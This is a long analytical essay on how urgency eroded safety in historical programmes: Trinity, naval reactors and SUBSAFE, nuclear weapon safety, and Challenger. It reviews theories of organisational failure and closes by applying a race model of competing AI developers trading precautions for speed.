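The longest delays to the American bomb had nothing to do with safety. According to Ord, the programme spent three years under a slow, poorly funded committee. Its head, Lyman Briggs, kept a crucial British report on the feasibility of a bomb from American scientists for five months. That delay was at least 30 times as long as Groves would have waited for better weather at Trinity. Yet the Secretary of War had instructed Groves to save even a single day wherever he could, and anyone on the project who foresaw a day's delay had to telephone Groves directly.

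The largest time savings came mostly from methods that mainly risked money. Ordering the B-29 from blueprints saved roughly eight months, and overlapping the steps of vaccine development probably saved years.

### When does haste pay?

A made-up example shows how much depends on the rival. A government has a new technology ready to use. A precaution would take four weeks and remove a 5% chance of a disaster. Losing the race would be ten times as bad as the disaster. Skipping the precaution is then the better choice if

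chance that the rival finishes during the delay × 10 > 5%

The break-even point is therefore 0.5%. The precaution changes the result only if the rival finishes during those four weeks, so the rival's chance of winning eventually doesn't matter here. If the rival is equally likely to finish in any week of the next two years, the chance that it finishes in those four is 4 ÷ 104, or 3.8%.

| Belief about the rival | Chance it finishes in the four weeks | Better choice |
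|---|---|---|
| It will finish at some point in the next two years | 3.8% | Skip the precaution |
| It will finish at some point in the next ten years | 0.8% | Skip, but only just |
| There is a one in ten chance that it is trying, and it would then finish within two years | 0.4% | Take the precaution |
| It is not trying | 0 | Take the precaution |

The technology and the danger are the same in every row. The decision would change only if the 3.8% estimate were about eight times too high. The 1959 missile forecast was 6 to 20 times too high, so an error that large is quite possible.

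The example also supports Ord's view that fear of a rival can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong, because a 13% chance that the rival is in the two-year race is enough to justify skipping the precaution. But checking first is still valuable. If the government thinks that chance is 50%, it will skip the precaution and accept a 5% risk of disaster. If it could first find out for certain, it would skip the precaution only half the time, and the average risk would fall to 2.5%.

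Officials can also exaggerate how bad it would be to finish second. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls wanted a British bomb mainly as a counter-threat to a German one, so finishing a few weeks late might have been bearable. If losing the race is only as bad as the disaster, the break-even point rises to 5%, and the precaution is worth taking even in the two-year race.

In a war or an epidemic, a decision to delay has to account for the deaths that waiting causes. Health officials can count weekly deaths, and engineers can test a valve or burn a mock-up to estimate the chance of disaster, but a rival's progress is harder to check because the rival hides it or lies about it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" when he had hardly any that could reach America.

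But the government does not need to know anything about the rival to decide on a precaution that causes no delay, such as measuring iodine in Utah's milk.

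## When has caution held under the same pressure?

Most of the cases so far went wrong, so they cannot show whether an urgent programme can be careful and still succeed. Two American Cold War programmes are better evidence. The Navy put nuclear reactors into submarines, and the weapons laboratories tried to ensure that a nuclear bomb would not explode in a plane crash. Both programmes worked to deadlines in competition with the Soviet Union. However, they are famous partly because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often caution holds under such pressure.

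### Rickover's reactors

Captain Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, took charge of the new Naval Reactors programme in 1948. According to Wikipedia's *Naval Reactors*, the programme went from almost nothing to a working submarine, the *Nautilus*, in seven years. It moved fast partly by overlapping steps. Rickover's engineers built a full-size version of the reactor on land in Idaho and started it in 1953, while the shipyard was still working on the *Nautilus*. As with the B-29, building before testing risked money, but no crew went to sea until the land reactor had shown that the design worked.

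Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and his office controlled the reactors from design to operation. He interviewed officers himself, and crews trained on working reactors ashore. When Congress asked about his approach to safety after the Three Mile Island accident, he spent most of his statement on training operators (*1979 Rickover Testimony on Safety Philosophy*).

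In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on the *Nautilus* during a test at the dock. The shipyard had fitted the wrong kind of pipe, and nobody could be sure where else it had done so. Rickover made the yard replace all the suspect pipe, even though this delayed the ship's first voyage until January.

Putting design and safety in one office creates a conflict of interest. But Rickover ran the programme for 34 years, so he could expect to answer for his own mistakes. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, President Reagan formalised the organisation by executive order the day after Rickover retired in 1982 and gave later directors eight-year terms. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* explains that the law still makes the office responsible for everything from research to disposal, including health and environmental safety.

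Rickover reported in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976) that no accident had damaged a reactor's fuel. The U.S. nuclear fleet then numbered 152 vessels. The Soviet Union, which had similar reasons to hurry, sent the submarine K-19 to sea without a backup cooling system. When its reactor lost coolant in July 1961, crew members improvised one in intense radiation, and eight of them died within weeks.

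### The loss of the *Thresher*

Rickover's office had authority over the reactor but not over the rest of the ship. On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. It had left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard the day before for trials after maintenance (Houston, 2020, *USS Thresher*).

The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During the maintenance, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, a new method, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the whole ship might therefore have had more than 400 bad joints:

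3,000 × 0.14 = 420

This was clearly a safety shortcut, because to protect the schedule, the Navy limited testing that was finding faults.

Nobody knows exactly why the *Thresher* sank. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt spray then shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes. Rickover's own procedures for restarting the reactor took time, which may have made things worse, and he later shortened them.

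### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it created SUBSAFE, a certification programme. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Certification requires evidence on design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers sign a record of each critical job, and work without that record does not count, however well it was done. Anyone who later opens a certified system must also document and sign for that work. A rule like this shifts the burden of proof to those who say the work is sound. The *Thresher* sailed despite known faults, with some 2,855 joints unchecked by ultrasound.

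Auditors examine each submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul, checking a sample of the records and the installed equipment. They also inspect the organisations that do the work, including shipyards, contractors and the programme's own headquarters, and watch some of the work in progress.

Three independent offices take part in the final decision. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. The engineering authority sets the technical requirements and the safety office runs the audits, and representatives of both must be present and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The manager cannot waive a technical requirement to save time, because only the engineering authority can approve an exception.

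### SUBSAFE's record

No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk. Sullivan contrasts this with the 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, one every three years. The comparison flatters SUBSAFE, because submarines of the 1920s were much more primitive. Only three of the 16 sank after 1945, one of them after a battery explosion and another after a collision. If losses like the *Thresher* happened once in 18 years, the next 63 years would have brought three or four, with about a 3% chance of none:

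*e*^(−63/18) ≈ 0.03

A rate based on a single sinking is very uncertain, so luck remains a possible explanation. More direct evidence came in 2005, when the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One man died, but the submarine surfaced and reached port.

The Navy did lose the *Scorpion* in May 1968, with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, describes the cause as unknown, which leaves open whether SUBSAFE would have prevented it. The *Scorpion* was not certified, so its loss cannot show that certification failed. But the case does show that the Navy's caution had limits, because the Navy had postponed much of the submarine's SUBSAFE work the year before to get it back to sea sooner.

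A review in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy caught the problem without losing a submarine because it had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in 1985, before the Challenger disaster added urgency.

The audits relied on signed records, which left them vulnerable to fraud. They failed to catch a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, who falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017.

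### Preventing accidental nuclear explosions

Nuclear weapons contain conventional explosives, which a crash or fire can set off. Under the American rule of one-point safety, if those explosives detonate from any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) recounts how nuclear weapons already in service turned out to fall short on safety. The United States suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, after a final series of tests that dealt mostly with one-point safety. Some designs seemed to pass, and production and deployment went ahead. In June 1959, two Los Alamos scientists, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that puzzling results from those tests might mean that several weapons were unsafe. The safety of four systems that had entered service in 1958 was in doubt.

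The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews handled the weapons. Los Alamos proposed small underground experiments that would release almost no nuclear energy, and its director insisted that President Eisenhower understand their full implications. The experiments began in January 1960, and by April the laboratory had answered the most urgent questions. By luck, it had already tested a safer version of one weapon, so the military could modify those in service. Another weapon had no tested alternative and could not be deployed until well after testing resumed in late 1961.

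The modification mattered in January 1966, when a B-52 bomber and a tanker aircraft collided over Palomares, Spain. The ordinary explosive in two hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification.

They conclude that a test ban can get a nuclear power into serious trouble. But their laboratory had a stake in testing, and the same events support a different lesson. The military deployed weapons before anyone understood the test results, and the pause in testing gave the designers time to discover the problem.

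*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired safety engineer, explains how the limits on accidental nuclear yield became stricter in 1968. Designers had been able to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield from an accident that started at the worst point, on the grounds that an accident had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting there, which made the combined chance one in a million. The new wording applied the one-in-a-million limit to every point, which made it a thousand times stricter at the worst one.

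That year Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, also limited the chance of an explosion caused by faulty components to one in a million per accident, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Earlier requirements had set a limit of one in a million without making clear what it applied to. If it applied to each weapon, it allowed about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion in a stockpile of 10,000. The new limit for normal conditions reduced this to 1 in 100,000.

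### The dispute over older weapons

It was harder to fix existing weapons than to set limits for new ones. A weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise, and each added safeguard is another part that could fail in war. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that, for this reason, the Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. Schedules were also an obstacle. Stevens describes a manager at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' electrical systems, who would rather accept a less safe switch than a late one. The engineers fixed the switch in time.

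After Sandia's engineers found that fire could make supposedly safe circuits behave unpredictably, they developed better safeguards. In February 1974, two Sandia vice presidents opposed adding these to older bombs, arguing that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway.

Another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that November. He wanted the government to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others within about ten years. Until then, he wanted aircraft on alert to carry them only when national security absolutely required it. Stevens describes the response as mostly delaying actions.

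By 1990 only half the stockpile had the new safeguards. That year the government temporarily removed one missile, the SRAM-A, from bombers on alert because of safety concerns, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a report to Congress by Drell, Foster and Townes (1990). The government had delayed new weapons when safety required it, but took decades to extend the same caution to many of the old ones.

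### Near misses and the price of safety

In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. On other flights, short circuits or human error had left such switches in the armed position. In 2008, a fire in a Wyoming missile silo went unnoticed for five days but did not damage the warhead.

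The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion does not prove that the weapons were safe, just as NASA's long experience with pure oxygen did not prove that the Apollo 1 cabin was safe. In many early accidents, the bomb's nuclear core was not installed, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Engineers therefore rely on several independent safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both will fail together once in a million, provided that their failures are independent. But a single crash can disable several safeguards, as happened at Goldsboro.

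The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* makes the opposite criticism, that upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. It notes that no one is known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, with the possible exception of clean-up crews. But past injuries are a poor guide to a rare event that could destroy a city. The criticism is stronger when the government could retire a doubtful weapon instead of paying to improve it.

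### What the careful programmes shared

| | Naval reactors | SUBSAFE | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authority | An office with standing in two agencies | Engineering and safety offices independent of the programme manager | Safety engineers outside the project teams |
| Written limits | Technical requirements | A safety manual | One in a million, four pounds of TNT |
| Who could say no | The director | Any of three offices | Safety reviewers and senior Pentagon officials |

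Stevens gives two examples of people using this power. In 1967, Sandia's Bob Reed objected to the safety arrangements for an underground nuclear test meant to release natural gas. The organisers postponed the test to make changes. The test director tried to have Reed removed from safety reviews, but failed.

In 1972 the Army defended an anti-missile system by applying a weaker limit than one in a million. Walske, who had written the one-in-a-million limit, objected and had specialists assess the whole system. They found some faults that the Army could correct. For those it could not correct in time, a new rule kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo, although this made deployment harder.

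The Navy could impose SUBSAFE on its contractors because it buys every American submarine. The FDA had no such monopoly, but it could still hold competing companies to its two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines because they could not sell in the United States without its permission. Caution held in both cases because no company could avoid the authority's rules.

A large budget helps with audits, records and expert staff. Even the Navy struggled, and Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts made him worry about its ability to oversee submarine work properly. Giving someone the right to refuse is much cheaper, and the wartime flying safety reforms also cost little.

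Copying such a system takes time. NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 and completed its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) that December. Less than two months later, the space shuttle Columbia broke up, killing seven astronauts. The accident investigators then cited SUBSAFE as a model. In 2003, an official from Naval Reactors cautioned that its lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions and cultures.

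Caution under pressure depends most on knowing the hazard. Everyone understands that flooding can sink a submarine, and engineers can measure an explosion in pounds of TNT. NASA could not have set a useful limit for the oxygen in Apollo 1 until somebody recognised the danger it posed during ground tests. The Los Alamos scientists discovered an unexpected fault in 1959, but they were already looking for ways that an accident could cause a nuclear explosion.

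## Which decision patterns recur when urgency overrides caution?

Seven patterns recur in the hurried decisions, and the Trinity test shows all of them at least in part. None is a mistake in itself, and there are good reasons for some.

### The seven patterns

When a deadline is fixed from outside, earlier delays reduce the time for safety checks, which usually come last because engineers cannot test something until they have built it. If a programme allows ten months for building and two for testing, a 10% overrun in building uses up half the testing time. Outside events influenced the timing when Haig attacked at Loos to support a French offensive, when Groves wanted a result before the Potsdam conference, and when Soviet leaders wanted Soyuz 1 in orbit around May Day.

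Often one person or office was responsible for both speed and safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both ran the Nevada tests and told nearby residents whether the fallout was dangerous, and polio vaccine manufacturers largely tested their own batches. This arrangement favours speed, because a delay is certain and noticed at once, while an accident may never happen. It is riskiest when the harm takes decades to appear, because the person who decided will have moved on. Rickover also held both responsibilities, but he ran the naval reactor programme for 34 years, so he was likely to still be in charge when problems appeared.

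Secrecy meant to keep out enemies also keeps out people who might find a mistake or object to the risk. No outsider checked the calculations on igniting the atmosphere, and Hanford's neighbours could not ask about the iodine releases because they did not know about them. Secrecy can also hide the harm afterwards. The men exposed in the mustard gas chamber tests kept silent even with their own doctors, so nobody learned what the tests had done to them.

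The burden of proof can shift to those who want to stop. Evidence about a new technology is usually thin on both sides, so whoever has to prove their case tends to lose. General Kamanin doubted that Soyuz 1 would succeed but felt he lacked a strong enough reason to object. The swine flu programme had no second decision on whether to begin injections, so the injections went ahead by default.

Officials sometimes set or loosened a safety limit just before use, when they already knew which limits the plan could meet. Oppenheimer approved the evacuation rule for Trinity six days before the test. The government relaxed the testing rules for polio vaccine when it licensed the vaccine, and the FDA let the military give unapproved drugs without consent weeks before the Gulf War began. Limits set late are not always lax, since the FDA's two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines also came shortly before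 use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI developers now invoke a race with China to justify looser limits than those American engineers worked out for nuclear power during the Cold War. This comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it was, because it omits how the weapons programme set its limit for Trinity.

Decision-makers often gained time by taking risks that fell on people who had no say in the decision, such as the ranchers near the Trinity test site, the islanders of Rongelap and the villagers along the Techa River.

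Finally, emergency practices can continue after the emergency ends, because they go on until somebody decides to stop them. Hanford kept releasing large amounts of iodine after Japan's surrender, and Slotin died in peacetime from an experiment he did by hand, as was done during the war.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint.

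The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the joints. In 1977 a test showed that pressure pulled the joint open instead of closing it, and Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In 1981 the shuttle's second flight came back with a damaged ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

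A safety check added to the problem, because the gas that technicians pumped in to test the seals could blow holes in the putty protecting them. As technicians raised the test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage in one type of joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

On a flight in April 1985, one main O-ring never sealed, and gas damaged the backup too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

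Cold made the rings slower to spring back. In a laboratory test at 100°F (38°C), a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

The forecast for the *Challenger* launch was 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the O-rings had flown. George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said the advice appalled him but that he would not overrule it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then approved the launch.

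Lund told the Presidential Commission that the usual roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove it, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind after finding in the original records that NASA had followed its own procedures. After each flight with damaged O-rings, engineers looked for the cause and made a repair, and the next shuttle came back safely. Over several years, they came to treat damage that had once alarmed them as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

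AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Diane Vaughan's book, lists two causes besides the launch schedule. Knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organisation, and staff explained away unwelcome results. The Rogers Commission was harsher on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the booster joints were hazardous.

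Vaughan's theory fits the years up to 1985 better than the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers no longer regarded the damage as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in July 1985 that a similar failure in another joint could kill a crew. The managers still treated the risk as acceptable, and their view prevailed because the burden of proof had been reversed.

In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before. Vaughan describes both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents as a gradual slide into disaster. The official *Columbia* investigators agreed, but they had worked closely with her, so their report is not an independent test of her theory.

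Normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a risky practice as normal, requires a run of apparent successes. NASA had repeatedly used pure oxygen with apparent success before the Apollo 1 fire, as Los Alamos had with experiments done by hand. The theory cannot explain the risks taken at Trinity, because it was the first test of its kind.

### Groupthink

Many scholars first explained the *Challenger* decision as groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced the idea in 1971, proposed that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop looking for faults in their plan. He developed the theory from a few American failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and compared them with two decisions that had gone well.

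Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews the evidence on groupthink, including his own work on *Challenger*. He and a colleague found 88 statements in the commission's report that bore on groupthink, about two thirds of which supported it. Vaughan objected that 34 people had joined the telephone conference and some did not know each other. Roberto (2008), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, presents this as a sharp rebuke to the accepted view. The objection is strong because Janis considered a close-knit group essential to groupthink.

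Experiments have given groupthink theory little support. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found weak or no evidence that closer groups show more groupthink. A pooled analysis of nine studies found no overall link between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes a 2000 experiment that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two and significantly contradicted seven.

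Defenders reply that most experiments never created groups whose members felt they belonged together. That may be true, but it only explains why the evidence is missing. Aldag and Fuller also point out that the theory rests on a small, fairly restricted set of cases, although people have since applied it much more widely.

The evidence about leaders is better. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders considered fewer solutions or mentioned fewer facts. In another, groups that expected to answer for their decision were less willing to take risks. Marshal Nedelin refused to have a faulty rocket drained of fuel before repairs, and these findings fit his case whether or not his staff were close-knit.

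Time pressure did not predict groupthink in two re-analyses of historical cases, although other researchers wanted to give it a larger role in the theory.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that looked for the causes of accidents in the design of the technology. He did so after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he blamed on the system and "not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In some systems, the parts affect each other in ways nobody can foresee. If the parts are also tightly linked, a small fault spreads before anyone can understand it. Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents, which he called normal accidents. Backup devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated.

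Other researchers replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found skilled staff who watched constantly for small failures and could act on them without waiting for orders. On an American carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both sides. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has killed many people. Perrow conceded that he might have classified some systems partly by how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. Hopkins adds in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the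 theory applies to very few accidents and that its terms are badly defined. However, the record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence against Perrow than it looks, because a single switch may have prevented an explosion at Goldsboro.

The research on reliable organisations has a different weakness. The researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether the habits they saw had produced those records. They also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The staff understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. People hurrying to use a new weapon or spacecraft have none of these advantages. Leveson and colleagues report that before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline.

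The sailor's power to stop a landing works because sending an aircraft around again is almost always safe. Postponing a bomb test is usually safe too, so a similar rule could have worked at Trinity or Bikini. Such a rule would work less well for a vaccine in an epidemic, because stopping also kills people.

Few of the hurried cases were normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The loss of the *Thresher* comes closest, if a leak did shut down the reactor while ice blocked the air pipes. In most of the others, people skipped an ordinary precaution against a hazard they knew about.

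### Experiments on hurried choices

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a 50% chance of a larger amount. In the Austrian experiments, for example, they could accept a sure loss of €4 or take a 50% chance of losing €10. One group had to answer within 7 seconds, while another had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

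| | Gambled when hurried | Gambled after a forced wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid a certain loss | 53.3% | 45.6% | 7.7 points |
| Instead of a certain gain | 60.8% | 67.3% | −6.5 points |

Hurried people took more risks to avoid a loss and fewer to increase a gain, though both differences were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Their choices were also more erratic.

The last experiment added a group with no time rule. When facing a loss, this group gambled in 45.4% of its choices, almost the same as the 45.3% among hurried people. People forced to wait gambled in 39.5%. The gap between the hurried and the delayed people therefore seems to exist because waiting reduced gambling, not because hurrying increased it.

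*Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2011) found the opposite for losses, where time pressure made people more cautious. A later version reports the same result from two experiments. Kirchler and colleagues point out that these experiments were smaller, with 176 and 95 participants, and allowed only 4 seconds. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled.

These experimental results don't transfer easily to a large organisation. The participants knew the odds, decided alone and risked only a few dollars or euros. Groves had months to plan for fallout, and even Thiokol's managers had half an hour. The deadline at Trinity did harm mainly by ruling out a wait for better weather, which has little to do with thinking too fast. The experiments slightly support requiring a pause before a dangerous step, though a pause is useful mainly if somebody uses it to check something.

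### How often each pattern appears

The table scores 15 hurried cases, followed by three in which caution largely held. "Part" means that a pattern appeared in a weaker form or affected only some of the people involved. The scores are judgments, and someone who did not know how each case ended might score several differently.

| Case | Outside date | Speed and safety together | Secrecy | Burden on objectors | Late limits | People with no say | Outlived the emergency |
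|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at Loos | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Mustard gas tests | – | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Yes | Yes |
| B-29 | Yes | Part | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Hanford | – | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Atmospheric ignition | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Trinity fallout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada tests | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | – | Yes | Yes |
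| Castle Bravo | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Mayak | – | Yes | Yes | – | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo 1 | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – | Part | – |
| Soyuz 1 | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | – | Part | – |
| *Challenger* | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | – |
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | – | Yes | Part | – | Yes | Part | – |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Part | Part | – | Yes | – | – | Part |
| Gulf War drugs | – | Part | – | – | Yes | Yes | Part |
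| *Careful:* *Nautilus* | Part | Yes | Part | – | – | – | – |
| *Careful:* Apollo 8 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Careful:* COVID-19 vaccines | Part | – | – | – | Part | – | Yes |

In all 15 hurried cases, the same people were at least partly responsible for both speed and safety. In 14, some of the people at risk had little or no say. The exception is the swine flu vaccine, which people could refuse. Ten cases involved secrecy. A deadline imposed from outside is clear in only five cases and absent from seven. The rarest pattern is limits being set or loosened at the last moment, which is clear in four cases.

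The burden of proof is clearly reversed in only four cases, but this pattern is easy to miss because it appears in the record only if somebody objected and somebody else wrote it down. Without Lund's testimony, that column might be blank for *Challenger*.

All three careful programmes faced an outside date to some degree, so a deadline does not have to defeat caution. In none of them did objectors have to prove the danger. That may be a real difference, but 10 of the 18 cases show no sign of the pattern, so three picked at random would all lack it about 15% of the time:

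(10 ÷ 18) × (9 ÷ 17) × (8 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.15

None of the three imposed the risk on people who had no say, either. The choice of cases exaggerates this contrast, though, because harm to bystanders is one reason the hurried cases became notorious.

The cases in the table are also less independent than they look. Five come from the American nuclear weapons programme, which kept many of the same staff and habits from one decision to the next. Secrecy is clear in only three of the other ten.

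Famous cases like these cannot show how often a pattern leads to harm. Finding out would require scoring a large sample of urgent programmes without knowing how they ended. Vaughan took a step in this direction by studying a system that mostly gets things right, air traffic control, which she calls her "negative case" (Vaughan 2024).

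## Which lessons carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

AI companies are competing to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, and some of their leaders warn that people could lose control of these systems. Many writers compare this competition with the race for the atomic bomb. The comparison matters most if competition leads developers to give up precautions, and a simple mathematical model suggests when it would.

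### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to µ. It also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

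A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so if *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter µ is large, but a weak team can win by cutting safety when µ is small.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and it has now made that victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

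*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and for teams that know every team's capability. In the second case, ∆ is the leader's lead over the second team. In the table, *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, and safety never exceeds 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
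|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − µ*n*/((*n*+1)*k*) if µ < *k*, otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | ∆/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) if µ < *e*, otherwise the same plus (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) |

For two teams with the greatest enmity (*e* = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
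|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |

When µ is 2, teams with no information about capabilities take every precaution, but teams that can see each other's capabilities face a 42% chance of disaster. If the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.2, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that the rival could win by dropping all precautions. At 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

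More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams and µ still at 2, the three risks become 60%, 67% and 67%. Less enmity (*e*) makes the race safer. With two teams, halving *e* lowers the risks to 0%, 19% and 23%. Lower enmity can also change which kind of knowledge is more dangerous. If *e* is 0.5 and µ is 1, teams that know everyone's capability face a 42% risk, while teams that know only their own face a 56% risk.

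The finding about information is compatible with the earlier argument for checking on a rival, because they concern different kinds of information. In the earlier example, the government did not know whether its rival was racing at all, whereas the model assumes that everyone is. Learning that nobody else is racing removes a reason to skip precautions, but learning that a rival is just behind adds one. The Allies did not know whether Germany was racing, while AI companies know a lot about how close their rivals are because they can test each other's models as soon as they are released.

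The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although many of the precautions officials skipped in the past would have taken little or no time. It also assumes that each team chooses only once, with no chance to learn from a small accident.

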